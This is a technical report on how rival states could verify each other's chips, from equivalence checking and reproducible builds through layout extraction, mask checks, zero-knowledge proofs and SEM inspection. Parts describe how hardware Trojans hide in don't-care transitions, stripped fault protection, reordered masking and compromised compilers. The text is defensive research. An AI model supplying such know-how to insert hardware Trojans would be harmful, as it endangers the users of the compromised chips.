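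Such proofs have taken a lot of work. Donaldson (2026) reports in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* that CompCert, a C compiler, has about 6,000 lines of compiler code and 32,000 lines of proof, while the seL4 operating-system kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 165,000 lines of proof. Adding one feature to seL4 required about a person-year of re-verification. Donaldson expects the work to decrease because language models have become good at writing proofs. Nobody has to trust the model, since a proof assistant checks what it writes.

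For dual fabrication, verifying an equivalence checker seems more worthwhile than verifying a synthesis program. A synthesis program has to produce small, fast circuits for every new cell library, while a checker only has to check whether an existing circuit is correct, and the same checker works for every foundry. According to Pardalos and colleagues, researchers have so far built verified checkers only for very simple circuits without memory. Cutting the design at its registers leaves circuits without memory, but many are larger than those examples.

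### Separate computers and repeatable builds

Each state should run its checks on its own computers, with software it compiled itself, so that it doesn't have to trust the other state's staff or machines. It still has to open the netlist and layout files that the other state sends. *HeisenTrojans* (2023) describes bugs in commonly used design tools that let a maliciously crafted input file take control of the computer. Each state should therefore open the files on an isolated machine that holds none of its own designs, and should never use that machine to build its own chip.

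It also helps if anyone who runs the same tools on the same source gets bit-for-bit identical files. If State A publishes its RTL, tool versions and settings, and two laboratories independently reproduce its netlist from them, then no one altered the netlist on State A's machine alone. The same check on the layout would reveal any extra shape.

Layout programs don't always produce the same layout twice, as Baker and colleagues warned. Cosgrove and colleagues name random seeds and small changes in the input as causes. The states would have to fix the seeds, the exact program versions and perhaps the number of processor cores. GDSII files also record the time of writing, so the design flow must set a fixed date. The recipient also needs the process kit, which is easy to provide only if the kit is open.

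A repeatable build does not show that the result is correct, because a bug in Yosys will reappear in every laboratory that runs the same version. It is most useful for the layout, where a laboratory can quickly find differences between the original file and the rebuilt one.

### Thompson's attack on the compiler

Compiling the checker oneself is not enough if the compiler is compromised. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He imagined a compiler that recognises the source code of the login program and adds a secret password. It also recognises its own source code, and adds both modifications whenever someone compiles a new version of it. The attacker can then delete the malicious code from the source, so that reading the source reveals nothing but each new compiler still carries the attack.

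A state could use the same method against an equivalence checker. The state's compiler would recognise the checker's source code and make the compiled checker report "equal" whenever a netlist contains a particular Trojan.

David A. Wheeler developed a reply called diverse double-compiling. It needs a second compiler, T, that is unlikely to contain the same attack:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with the suspect compiler, and confirm that the result is identical to the suspect program.
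2. Compile the same source with T. The result has different machine code, but it should behave as the source describes.
3. Compile the source again, this time with the program from step 2.
4. Compare the result with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden attack, it and the program from step 2 behave identically, so they compile the same source into the same file. If it has a hidden attack that T doesn't add, the files differ. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. T can be slow and have other flaws, as long as it doesn't insert the same attack. Each state can choose its own T, which makes a shared attack hard to arrange.

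A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read the source. The computer's processor could also misbehave in principle. A small certificate checker reduces this risk because a state can run it on machines from several makers, including some built before the agreement.

### Open or commercial tools

Open tools make nearly all of these remedies possible. Anyone can read and recompile Yosys, compare its output with another laboratory's, or write a proof about part of it. Sauter and colleagues list a transparent chain of trust from RTL to layout among the benefits of open tools. Outsiders can also follow what happens to a bug. The Yosys developers fixed most of the bugs Herklotz and Wickerson found in their tool within a day, while those found in Vivado were still unfixed when the paper appeared.

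Commercial secrecy hinders even basic testing. Licence restrictions prevented Pardalos and colleagues from naming the three checkers they tested. Cosgrove and colleagues couldn't test Quartus with their method, partly because some of its cells are encrypted. An inspecting state that received encrypted cells would face the same obstacle.

A rival of the United States is unlikely to accept a pass from Conformal or Formality as proof, because the vendors of both are American companies. Commercial tools do have strengths. Quartus Prime, for example, passed all of Herklotz and Wickerson's tests. Large customers use commercial tools every day, and some vendors have them certified to safety standards, though Cosgrove and colleagues point out that certification doesn't rule out bugs. Open projects also carry a risk, since they accept code from strangers and a state could send them a malicious contributor.

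An agreement could allow both kinds by specifying the evidence instead of the tools. The making state would hand over its netlist, the cell models and the list of register pairs, and could produce them with any software. The inspecting state would generate the clauses with its own reader, and an open certificate checker that both states had examined would replay the proof for every compare point. Either state could also run a commercial checker. If the commercial checker found a difference, the state could publish the input values that produced it, and the chip would be held until engineers had explained the difference. If it found none, the result would reassure the state that ran it, but the other state wouldn't have to accept it.

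## What a passed equivalence check leaves out

If every compare point passes and both states trust the programs that checked them, the netlist gives the same 0s and 1s as the reference design on every clock tick, provided that nobody disturbs the chip. Both chips can still share a flaw in the reference design. Each can also have its own weaknesses, because synthesis may remove protection against physical attack and the proof doesn't cover the chip's power draw or radio emissions.

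### Flaws in the reference design

*AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for a weakness in NVDLA, an AI accelerator that Nvidia published as an open design. The team studied the module that receives configuration requests and passes them to the accelerator's other units. A request is 50 bits long and has no field for the sender's privileges, so the module can't tell an authorised sender from any other. In simulation the team sent 31 requests, and the module forwarded 30. The other had an address that belongs to no unit.

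Hasan and colleagues don't claim that every NVDLA chip is vulnerable, because the circuits around the module may filter requests first. But a faithful netlist of this module will forward those requests whichever foundry fabricates it. Language models drafted the threats and tests, which suggests that each state could run a similar search cheaply with its own models.

The SHA-256 module could have a comparable flaw. If the reference design responded to the `read` pin at any time, someone could raise the pin during the 64 rounds, collect intermediate values and work out parts of the message. The module would still pass every published SHA-256 test, since an ordinary test raises `read` only at the end. A state can rule this out by using a model checker, a program that searches a design's possible behaviours, to prove that the data-out pin stays at 0 outside the read-out phase.

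Such proofs cover only the properties that somebody thought of. Comparing the RTL with a complete, independent model of the chip would give more assurance. Hallman, Landoll and colleagues point out in *An Automated Pre-silicon IP Trustworthiness Assessment for Hardware Assurance* that this comparison may prove that the RTL contains no functional Trojans, but that few designs have such a model. SHA-256 is a favourable case because the standard defines every hash exactly. Each state could write its own model from the standard, add the agreed behaviour of the six pins, and prove that the reference design matches.

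### Undefined values and unused states

A Trojan can also hide in values that the RTL leaves undefined. Fern (2017) describes a small module whose two-bit control input selects one of three operations, one of which mixes the data with a key. For the fourth control value, the RTL assigns X to the output. Whoever controls synthesis can choose any output for that case, including one that reveals the key, without violating the specification. The ban on X values in the common design closes this gap.

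A state machine can have a similar gap even if its RTL contains no X. *A Symbolic Approach to Detecting Hardware Trojans Triggered by Don't Care Transitions* (Dai and Yavuz) analyses an audio encoder that has six states and stores the current one in three bits, so two of the eight possible values never occur in normal use. In the RTL, both unused values lead back to the idle state. After synthesis with either Yosys or Synopsys's Design Compiler, each could lead to any of the six normal states.

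Dai and Yavuz call a step from an unused state to a normal one a don't-care transition. To find these transitions, they translate the circuit into C++ and explore it with symbolic execution, which leaves the inputs unknown and follows every branch the program could take. The first run starts from reset and collects the states the circuit can reach. The second starts from every possible state, lasts one tick, and records which unused states lead to normal ones. Dai and Yavuz then continue from those points and look for outputs that never appeared in the first run.

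They applied this to the RTL and both netlists of 12 state machines. The number of don't-care transitions changed in seven:

| State machine | RTL | Yosys netlist | Synopsys netlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES key schedule | 3 | 15 | 9 |
| Second machine in the same AES design | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| AES decryption | 55 | 54 | 40 |
| Audio encoder | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| Serial port (UART) | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Serial port (RS232) | 15 | 12 | 12 |
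| Test-port controller | 0 | 0 | 28 |

Yosys added transitions to two machines, and Design Compiler added transitions to five. In some rows, including both serial ports, the programs also changed the number of states the machine can reach, so those counts are not strictly comparable.

The AES key schedule shows why the transitions matter. In the RTL, a chip that an attacker forces into an unused state returns to the start and goes through every step. In the Yosys netlist it jumps straight to the step that produces the round key, and in the Synopsys netlist it skips the first two steps. Dai and Yavuz think skipping steps could weaken the encryption, though they did not work out by how much.

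A Trojan can use a don't-care transition as its trigger, so ordinary inputs will never set it off. Somebody has to force the chip into an unused state, for example with a voltage glitch. Under dual fabrication, the country that makes the chip may also operate the data centre where it sits, so it could both insert the Trojan and trigger it.

Krieg (2023), in *Reflections on Trusting TrustHUB*, describes TrustHUB as the de facto standard set of test Trojans, but none of its Trojans has this kind of trigger, so Dai and Yavuz made their own, based on the audio encoder and the RS232 serial port. Their method found all of these Trojans and raised no false alarms on the clean circuits. Ten of the encoder's 12 Trojans used transitions that exist only after synthesis, so a search of the RTL alone would have missed them. A full analysis of the encoder took just under two hours on the Yosys netlist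 and up to 11 hours on the Synopsys one.

These results come from Trojans that the detector's developers designed, so a hostile state's Trojans might be harder to find. The user also has to name the register that holds the state machine's state and choose how many ticks to explore, and a mistake in either can hide a Trojan. The method works on single blocks and has not yet scaled to whole chips. Dai and Yavuz could speed it up by running the last stage on the RTL, but only if synthesis preserves the state machine and the foundry is trustworthy, which an inspecting state can't assume.

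With re-encoding switched off, the one-tick equivalence proof already catches changed transitions because it also covers the unused values. For the SHA-256 module, it would confirm that the unused fourth phase returns to the reset state in both netlists.

Unused combinations also occur among ordinary signals inside the logic. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Why You Should Care About Don’t Cares*, showed that a Trojan can use these combinations to stay inactive until a fault triggers it, and so pass equivalence checking even when the RTL defines every value. If someone added the Trojan after synthesis, rebuilding the netlist from the published RTL would expose it.

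### Protection against faults

An attacker could use a laser to flip the `locked` register from 1 to 0, erasing the record of a mismatch. A designer can protect the register by storing three copies and raising an alarm when they differ. The copies always agree in an undisturbed chip, so a synthesis program may keep one and delete the others to save area. Once an engineer tells the equivalence checker that the copies always agree, the proof passes, because it only compares how the circuits behave without faults.

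Nasahl, Osorio and colleagues (2022), in *SYNFI*, found synthesis weakening protections in OpenTitan. Their open-source program, SYNFI, works on the netlist:

1. It extracts the part of the circuit that the engineer wants to test and makes two copies.
2. In one copy it changes the function of one or more gates, to imitate a fault.
3. It feeds both copies the same inputs and asks a SAT solver whether the fault can change the output without raising the alarm.
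4. It repeats this for every combination of gates that the engineer has specified.

One weakness was in the signal that makes the chip erase its flash memory before it enters a debugging state. The signal has four bits, 1001 for on and 0110 for off, so an attacker should have to flip all four. But the two outer bits always match, as do the two inner ones, so the commercial synthesis program built two registers instead of four, and two faults were enough. The team added a `set_dont_touch` instruction, which keeps the program from changing the chosen registers, and an attacker again needed four faults.

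Yosys weakened the state machine that controls AES encryption. The RTL gives the states codes that differ in at least three bits, so one or two flipped bits put the chip in an error state. With aggressive optimisation, two flips were enough to skip a state. Nasahl and colleagues point out that Yosys's `nofsm` option prevents this.

An inspecting state could catch the merged flash registers without fault analysis, because two registers in the reference design would have no separate counterparts in the netlist. It should therefore require one netlist register for each register in the RTL. But this wouldn't catch every loss of fault protection. OpenTitan uses a counter to limit how often its operating state can change, and the codes for the counter's last two values differ in three bits. In the netlist, a single gate fed the logic for all three bits, so one fault could stop the counter from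 advancing. Nasahl and colleagues consider this attack impractical because it would give the attacker only one extra state change.

SYNFI also confirmed that some protections had survived. An attacker still needed seven simultaneous faults in the state register to jump directly to the debugging state. In the AES block, however, the RTL itself lacked protection, and one fault could make the block release unfinished results. The team fixed this with three copies of the control logic and other checks. The original control logic took 211 gate equivalents, and the protected module took 909.

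Fault analysis takes much more computing time as the number of simultaneous faults rises. On a circuit of 356 gate equivalents, SYNFI needed about four and a half minutes for single faults and an hour for pairs. Triples came to 35 million combinations and took 38 hours on a 72-core server. Each result also holds only for the circuit state and the kinds of fault that the engineer specified. On the AES round counter, for example, Nasahl and colleagues tested only the step from 1 to 2. They argue that one step is enough to show that synthesis hasn't removed the protection, which seems reasonable if the protection might be lost by accident but not if someone might remove it deliberately. An inspecting state should test every step of a small counter.

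### Masking

Power analysis recovers secrets by measuring a chip's power use. One defence is masking, which splits each secret bit into shares. The chip might store a bit d as d0 = d ⊕ r and d1 = r, where r is a fresh random bit. Neither share reveals d on its own, but their XOR does, so the chip must never combine them on one wire.

Suppose the chip must multiply d by another secret bit c, whose shares are c0 and c1. The calculation includes the products c0·d0 and c0·d1. If the chip combined these directly with an exclusive-or, the wire would carry c0·d, which depends on the secret d. The design therefore exclusive-ors a new random bit into one of the products first. The order of the exclusive-ors does not affect the final result, so an optimising program may rearrange them, and an equivalence check will find the function unchanged.

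*Controller Datapath Aware Verification of Masked Hardware Generated via High Level Synthesis* (2026) demonstrates this with Vitis HLS, a program that turns C code into RTL. The researchers deliberately switched on an optimisation that rearranges long expressions, and it moved a random bit from c0·d1 to c0·d0. This made the circuit leak, and their masking checker found the flaw. If the states produced their reference design this way, both chips would leak, but if the rearrangement happened later, while one state was turning the RTL into its netlist, only that state's chip would leak.

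Timing within a tick also matters, because signals that reach a gate at slightly different moments can make its output briefly take wrong values, called glitches. According to *MaskedHLS* (2024), glitches can recombine the shares and remove the protection, so designers add registers to stop them from spreading. Glitches depend on the delays of each foundry's cells and wires, which a checker can allow for by assuming that signals may arrive in any order. *MaskedHLS* also says that masking checkers don't scale well to stronger protection. The SHA-256 module doesn't need masking because it holds no secret key, but a chip that signs records would if attackers could measure its power use.

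### Time, power and radio emissions

Equivalence checking covers timing in whole ticks. The SHA-256 module takes the same number of ticks for every block, and so does any matching netlist. If the reference design finished early for some messages, an observer could learn something about a message from the delay, and every matching netlist would have the same leak. A state can rule this out by proving on the RTL that the number of ticks never depends on the message. Neither proof covers delays within a tick, so those have to be measured on each chip.

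The proof doesn't cover power use either. A cell that leads to no compare point can't affect an output, but it uses power whenever it switches. If its switching depended on the monitored traffic, the supply current would carry information about that traffic. Synthesis normally deletes such cells, so an inspecting state can list any that remain and ask the making state to explain those that are not part of the clock tree or there for manufacturing reasons.

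Leakage from cells the chip needs is harder to judge. *Towards Secure Composition of Integrated Circuits and Electronic Systems* (2020) suggests looking for leaking gates during synthesis and for lower-level leakage during layout. Simulations can miss effects that appear only in silicon, so laboratories also have to measure finished chips.

A good leakage result for one state's chip is weak evidence about the other's. The energy a wire uses when it switches rises with the square of the voltage, so a wire at GF180MCU's 3.3 V uses about 7.6 times as much as a similar wire at SG13G2's 1.2 V. A signal too faint to measure on one chip may be readable on the other. Shielding, power filters and control over the chip's outputs can limit leakage.

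### Who can run the extra checks

For many of these checks, an inspecting state needs the making state's netlist but not the cells' geometry. SYNFI, for example, reads only each cell's name, pins and logical function from the LIB file. A foundry may be more willing to share that file than its GDSII files.

| Weakness | Extra check | Who can run it | Repeat for each foundry's version? |
|---|---|---|---|
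| Flaw in the reference design | Property proofs and comparison with an independent model | Anyone with the published RTL | No |
| Undefined values | Search of the RTL for X | Anyone with the published RTL | No |
| Don't-care transitions | Strict pairing of state registers, or symbolic execution | Inspecting state, with the netlist | Yes |
| Lost fault protection | Register count and fault analysis | Inspecting state, with the netlist and cell functions | Yes |
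| Lost masking | Masking checker | Inspecting state, with the netlist and cell functions | Yes |
| Timing in whole ticks | Proof that the number of ticks is fixed | Anyone with the published RTL | No |
| Power and radio emissions | List of cells outside all cones, simulation, laboratory measurement | Inspecting state, with the netlist, layout and sample chips | Yes |

The netlist checks, like the equivalence proof, should use the final netlist. The inspecting state has to repeat the checks whenever the making state changes its tools, settings or process kit.

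## Checking each state's layout before fabrication

The proofs described so far end at the netlist, but the foundry works from the layout. A GDSII file is a list of polygons, each with a layer number. It may also contain cell names, but whoever writes the file can give a cell any name. An inspecting state therefore has to extract a circuit from the polygons and confirm that it matches the netlist the state used in the equivalence proof. It then has to explain every shape that isn't part of the circuit.

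### From polygons to a netlist

1. An extraction program finds the transistors. There is one wherever a strip of polysilicon, the gate material, crosses an active region of the silicon. The well and implant layers drawn around it determine whether it is n-type or p-type.
2. The program traces the wires. Shapes that touch on one metal layer belong to the same wire, and vias join wires on neighbouring layers.
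3. It groups the transistors into cells. Two p-type transistors in parallel between the supply and an output, and two n-type transistors in series between that output and ground, make a two-input NAND gate.
4. It writes out the cells and their connections as a recovered netlist.
5. A comparison program matches the recovered netlist against the declared one.

Because a drawing doesn't need to name its internal wires, the program first groups cells and wires by simple features, such as a cell's type or the number of pins on a wire. It then splits each group by what its members connect to, and repeats this until every item has a single counterpart or some item has none. It must also allow for interchangeable pins, because a NAND gate works the same way with its inputs swapped.

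State B's version of the `locked` circuit has nine cells. If State B draws extra gates that hold `locked` at 0 when a secret pattern arrives, comparing the layout with the declared netlist will reveal unmatched cells. If State B also adds those gates to the netlist, the layout will match but the equivalence proof will fail. The two checks catch the change only if they use the same netlist file, so the inspecting state should compare the files' hashes.

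Running the equivalence proof directly on the netlist recovered from the layout can provide an additional cross-check. A layout-versus-schematic (LVS) comparison is still necessary because the proof ignores cells that affect no output.

To save time, many design flows extract only the wires between cells and identify each cell by its name and pins, without checking what is inside. This catches a misplaced wire but not an altered cell, so an inspecting state has to extract the layout down to the transistors.

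Recovering a circuit without a declared netlist is much harder. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how researchers attempting this moved from manual work to graph methods and machine learning. An inspecting state doesn't have to guess what a block of gates is for, because the making state has declared it.

### Accounting for every remaining shape

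LVS checks only the devices and wires that its rules define. A layout also contains many shapes that do no computing, and a Trojan could hide among them.

| Shape | Purpose | What the inspecting state should confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Filler cells | Keep power rails and wells continuous across gaps in a row | They contain no working transistors |
| Well taps | Connect the silicon under the cells to the supply and ground | They touch no signal wire |
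| Decoupling capacitors | Steady the supply voltage | They connect only to the supply and ground |
| Spare cells | Let engineers repair a design by changing only the metal masks | There are none |
| Antenna diodes | Drain charge that wires collect during manufacture | Each one appears in the final netlist |
| Metal fill | Keeps polishing even | Each piece is small and touches nothing |
| Seal ring, logos and alignment marks | Protect the chip's edge, identify it and line up the masks | They touch no signal wire |

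Spare cells are the most dangerous of these because their transistors are already in the silicon. A state could pass inspection with them disconnected, then change one metal mask to wire them into a Trojan. Ordinary companies keep spares because new masks are expensive, but a verification chip can do without spare cells.

Empty space in the layout also helps an attacker, because it gives the foundry room to add transistors later. The states could agree on a limit for the area of filler cells.

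An attacker may not need extra transistors for part of a trigger. A capacitor that gains a little charge each time a wire switches can count events without registers, and two ordinary metal plates close together form a capacitor. LVS would report the plates as wires, or omit them if they look like fill.

The inspecting state can find such additions systematically by subtraction. It removes every library cell from the drawing at the position where the layout places it, then every wire that LVS has matched to the netlist, checking those wires for odd widths and dead ends. Whatever remains must appear on an agreed list like the table above. If the making state has published a repeatable build, the inspecting state can use it to check the same shapes a second time.

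### Checking each cell against its logical model

The equivalence proof takes each cell's function from the Verilog file in the process kit. LVS usually compares a cell's layout with the kit's SPICE file. If both files come from the state making the chip, no check so far shows that they describe the same gate.

For a simple cell, the inspecting state can treat each transistor as a switch. An n-type transistor conducts when its gate is 1 and a p-type when its gate is 0. When both inputs of the NAND cell are 1, the two n-type transistors connect the output to ground, so the output is 0. In the other three cases, at least one p-type transistor connects the output to the supply and the path to ground is broken, so the output is 1. All four outputs match the model.

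Suppose the drawing leaves out the p-type transistor for input b. When a is 1 and b is 0, the output connects to neither the supply nor ground, so it keeps its previous value for a while, unlike the output in the Verilog model. If the SPICE file leaves out the same transistor, LVS passes, and only the check against the Verilog model finds the problem.

Flip-flops are harder to check because their output depends on earlier inputs. The inspecting state has to simulate the transistors through every combination of stored value, input, clock edge and reset. It should also simulate each cell at the highest and lowest permitted voltage and temperature, since a transistor drawn too narrow may work at room temperature and fail when the chip is hot.

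Each library needs this check only once, provided every copy of a cell in the layout is identical to the drawing that passed. A GDSII file normally stores a cell's drawing once and refers to it wherever the cell appears. The inspecting state should still compare the geometry, since a file could contain a second, slightly different drawing under another name. The SHA-256 module probably needs only a few dozen kinds of cell, so engineers could also examine each by eye.

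But the kit has to include the drawings, and ICsprout released its kit without them. Herman (2025), in *Integrated Circuits design using open-source EDA tools and open-source PDK's*, counts 745 standard cells in that kit. An inspecting state could check the wiring between those cells but not what is inside them.

### Magic, Netgen and KLayout

Three open-source programs can do most of this work. Magic edits layouts and extracts circuits from them. Netgen compares two netlists, and designers usually give it Magic's output. KLayout displays and edits layouts, and its scripts can extract a circuit and run LVS.

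All three depend on the rule files in the process kit. If the making state's foundry wrote them, the files need as much scrutiny as the layout. A rule that makes the program ignore everything under a certain marker layer may have an innocent use, such as skipping a company logo, but it would also hide a Trojan placed there.

Magic translates a GDSII file into its own layers and skips any layer that its rules don't list, with a warning. An inspecting state should treat that warning as a failure. KLayout loads every layer by default, so it is better than Magic for subtracting one drawing from another. It can need a lot of time and memory for large layouts, but the SHA-256 module is small. Netgen's set-up file can tell it to ignore certain cells or merge parallel transistors.

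Magic and KLayout were written separately, so a state can extract the circuit with both and compare the results. Neither will report a device that its rules don't define, such as a capacitor made from ordinary wires. For a confidential process, someone would probably have to translate the foundry's rules before an open-source program could use them.

### Why the masks differ from the layout

The foundry changes even a perfect layout before using it to print the chip. Optical blur rounds corners and shortens the ends of lines, so the foundry adds small bumps to the corners, widens the line ends, and sometimes places thin bars nearby that improve focus but are too narrow to print. This is called optical proximity correction. Foundries also calculate some masks, especially those for implants, by combining several drawn layers.

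Foundries also add new shapes, including any metal fill that the designer left to them. They place test structures, usually in the strips between chips, to measure whether the transistors and wires came out correctly, and these structures contain real transistors. Herman describes fully open test structures from IHP with documented layouts, so a foundry can publish its test structures if it wants to.

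Other customers on a shuttle run may not want inspectors to see their parts of the masks. A verification chip should therefore have its own set of masks, although this costs far more.

Anyone with the foundry's optical model can calculate what a mask will print and compare the result with the layout, but foundries guard these models closely. Without one, an inspector can still check that every mask shape either lies close to a drawn shape or is too thin to print. This check would reveal an added wire or transistor, but might miss a wire made slightly too narrow so that it wears out early.

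Implant masks are easier to check because their shapes are large and need little correction. That is useful because someone who wanted to change a transistor's doping would alter these masks. But a foundry can also change the doping by adjusting the implanting machine, which leaves no trace in the mask data.

### A record lodged before fabrication

The making state could later claim that its chip followed whichever layout best explained the inspectors' findings. To prevent this, it can lodge hashes of its files with the other parties before fabrication starts. The record would need to cover:

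- the final netlist from the equivalence proof
- the cell library and the rule files
- the complete layout, including the metal fill
- the data for each mask, and the contents of the strips between chips
- the tools, versions and settings that produced the files

After that, nobody can substitute another file without changing the hash. Any correction to the chip needs a new record and a new round of checks.

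If the layout is confidential, the state making the chip can divide it into regions and hash each layer of each region separately, so that it can show inspectors one part without revealing the rest. It needs to add a random number to each part before hashing, because a rival could otherwise guess a simple region's contents and confirm the guess by computing the hash.

The record doesn't prove that the foundry used those files. Inspectors could watch the mask-writing machine load a file whose hash matches, then seal the finished masks. But a state that controls the foundry could make a second set of masks elsewhere, so the inspecting state also has to examine finished chips.

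### When a state won't show its process kit

Everything above assumes that the inspecting state can see the cells' drawings and the rules for reading them. If the making state's foundry keeps these confidential, the states have several ways to proceed.

**An open kit** avoids the problem because the inspecting state, or anyone else, can do every check at home with its own software. But the making state then has to use one of the few processes with an open kit, and its own foundry may not offer one.

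**Inspection on the making state's premises** keeps the files in one place. Inspectors would bring their own extraction software and leave with only a result and the hashes. The main difficulty is finding a computer both sides accept, because the making state won't let a foreign machine leave after it has read the kit, and the inspectors have little reason to trust a machine their host prepared. One solution is to buy several ordinary computers together, let the inspectors pick one at random, and destroy its storage afterwards, though the inspectors would still remember some of what they saw.

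A cell library drawn for the treaty would let the states publish the cells while keeping the rest of the design kit secret. Engineers with access to the foundry's rules would draw a few dozen cells, and everyone could check each one against its logical model. Students did similar work in the ETH Zurich course, so the job doesn't require a large company.

Published cells reveal something about the rules, such as how close together two wires can be. The engineers can limit this by drawing everything larger than the minimum. This would make the chip bigger and slower, which hardly matters for a module that runs at 10 MHz. The foundry would have to agree to publication, and the states would need test chips to measure the new cells' delays. The pads would probably remain secret because they are difficult to design.

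A neutral examiner could sign the foundry's confidentiality agreement, run the checks and report only the outcome. Both states would have to trust the examiner's skill and honesty, and each would worry that the other had recruited someone on the examiner's staff. Each state could instead nominate an examiner, with both examiners required to agree, but the foundry might refuse an examiner chosen by the rival state.

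### Zero-knowledge proofs

The remaining option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An equivalence check ends with the claim that a list of clauses has no solution, and *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (Luo, Antonopoulos and colleagues, 2022) shows how to prove such a claim without revealing the reasoning.

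The ZKUNSAT protocol turns each clause into a polynomial. If p is numbered 3 and q is numbered 5, the clause "p or q" becomes (X − 3)(X − 5), and the clause "p" becomes X − 3. The shorter polynomial divides the longer one, which corresponds to p implying "p or q". Each step of the proof becomes a few equations between polynomials.

The prover commits to all the polynomials before the test, so it can't change them. The verifier then tests the equations at a random value of X. Two different polynomials agree at only a few values, so a false equation almost always fails the test. The verifier learns the number of steps in the proof and the length of the longest clause.

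Luo and colleagues used ZKUNSAT to check safety properties of Linux and Windows drivers in under five minutes each. A much harder proof, with 64,000 steps and clauses of up to 2,887 terms, took about three hours. ZKUNSAT ran out of memory on a proof with 600,000 steps.

In ZKUNSAT the clauses are public and only the proof is secret. If the clauses were also hidden, to protect a secret netlist, a dishonest prover could include both "p" and "not p" among them. Those two clauses contradict each other whatever the netlist does, so the proof would succeed even for a faulty chip.

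Shen, Huang and Jin (2026), in *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge*, address this with a protocol called ZK-CEC. It compares a secret circuit with a public specification, which is close to what dual fabrication needs. The verifier checks four things:

1. The public clauses really describe the specification.
2. The public and secret clauses together have no solution, so no input makes the outputs differ.
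3. The secret clauses on their own do have a solution, so they don't contradict themselves.
4. The secret clauses share no variables with the public ones except at the input and output pins.

Shen and colleagues tested 37 small circuits, running both sides on one server with 80 GB of memory per side. An optimised version merges steps of the proof and runs up to 2.9 times faster, but it reveals how many steps went into each merged group.

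| Secret circuit | Clauses | Proof steps | Time | Optimised time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit adder | 128 | 1,671 | 4 s | 2 s |
| 16-bit error-detecting code (CRC) | 206 | 16,742 | 43 s | 18 s |
| 5-bit multiplier | 436 | 100,619 | 7 min | 2.7 min |
| 6-bit multiplier | 683 | 667,234 | 69 min | 24 min |
| Substitution table of the AES cipher | 700 | 236,862 | 83 min | 29 min |
| 8-bit finite-field multiplier | 538 | 1,582,909 | 166 min | About 61 min |

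The AES table probably has only around 200 gates, counting three clauses per AND gate. On the two multipliers Shen and colleagues used to compare the methods, even the optimised protocol took about 2,500 times as long as an ordinary SAT solver. Runs on larger circuits ran out of time or memory.

The SHA-256 module is far larger, but cutting it at its registers leaves 18 additions of 32-bit numbers and a lot of simple logic. Shen and colleagues' 10-bit adder took about six seconds, so 18 adders of 32 bits would take about six minutes if the time grew in proportion to the width. This approach would work only if synthesis kept each addition separate and both states used its result as a compare point, which would reveal part of the netlist's structure. Nobody seems to have tried this approach on a hash function.

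The third check also looks too weak for a netlist that stays secret permanently. Suppose the specification copies input a to output y. The secret clauses "a is 0" and "y is 0" have a solution and never contradict the specification, but they don't describe a circuit. Shen and colleagues consider a sale, where the buyer eventually receives the design and would notice the problem. Rival states would need a further proof that the secret clauses all describe gates.

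In *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining*, Karthikeyan, Kharitonov and colleagues (2026) found that ZKUNSAT uses most of its memory on intermediate steps. They grouped the steps into chains of exactly 16, padding short chains so that the lengths reveal nothing. With 32 GB of memory for each side, they could check 357 of 510 proofs, up from 220. The clauses are still public, but the same padding might remove the extra leak in ZK-CEC's optimised version.

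*Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to prove that a secret system obeys a public rule, such as never waiting forever. Within two hours, its more general method handled about 4,000 states and a more restricted one handled about two million. The SHA-256 module's phase and round counter have only 256 combinations, so the general method might cover its control logic, but its data registers have far too many states.

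*BlindMarket* (Liu, Judson and colleagues, 2026) lets a buyer test a secret design against a property that the buyer also keeps secret. It verified 12 of 13 designs. It assumes that both sides follow the protocol and at worst try to learn more than they should, which is too generous an assumption for rival states. The October 2026 programme of the SPLASH conference also lists ZSafe, a method for proving safety properties of secret hardware.

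Earlier protocols relied on simulation. Pythia (Mouris and Tsoutsos) proves that a hidden netlist gives the right outputs for chosen inputs. *zk-Sherlock* (Mouris, Gouert and Tsoutsos, 2022) uses hidden simulations to look for signals that rarely switch, as a Trojan's trigger might. Neither can rule out a trigger that the chosen inputs never reach.

None of these protocols checks a layout, which is the larger difficulty when the process kit is secret. They hide the netlist, which a foundry may be willing to share, but don't cover the cell drawings, which it wants to protect. To cover the drawings, the making state would have to prove in zero knowledge that a secret drawing, extracted under secret rules, gives the proved netlist. This would require running an entire extraction program inside the proof.

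### What each option leaves open about the chip

None of the five options shows that the foundry followed the layout. They differ in what inspectors can later compare with a finished chip.

| Option | What inspectors can compare with the chip | What stays unproved before they open one |
|---|---|---|
| Open kit | The complete layout, in their own laboratory | Whether the masks and doping followed the layout |
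| Inspection on the premises | The complete layout, but only at the making state's site | The same, and whether the host's computer showed them the real files |
| Treaty library | Every cell and wire, but not the pads | The same as for an open kit, and what the pads contain |
| Neutral examiner | Nothing themselves, since the examiner has to do it | The same as for an open kit, and whether the examiner is honest |
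| Zero-knowledge proof | Nothing, unless the making state also opens the layout | Whether the chip has any connection to the proved netlist |

If the kit is secret, a treaty library looks like the best choice for the SHA-256 module. The module needs only six signal pads and a few power pads, so a neutral examiner could check only the pad drawings, and any mistake or dishonesty there would affect a much smaller part of the chip.

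## Comparing a finished chip with its layout

To find out what the foundry really made, the inspecting state has to open some finished chips and compare them with the layout that the manufacturing state deposited before fabrication.

Comparing a finished chip with its layout is much less work than reverse engineering an unknown chip. *Detecting Hardware Trojans Inserted by Untrusted Foundry using Physical Inspection* estimates that full reverse engineering takes 50 to 100 samples and months of work.

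### From a chip to a list of mismatches

1. The inspecting state picks chips at random and keeps them in its own custody.
2. Technicians remove the package, mill away most of the silicon from the back of the chip, and etch off more with a chemical until the lowest layer shows.
3. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) photographs that layer as many small, overlapping tiles.
4. A program stitches the tiles into one picture.
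5. Another program works out which point in the picture corresponds to each point in the layout.
6. It cuts out the picture of each cell and checks whether it looks like the type of cell that the layout puts there.
7. Inspectors look at every mismatch again, at higher magnification or on another chip.

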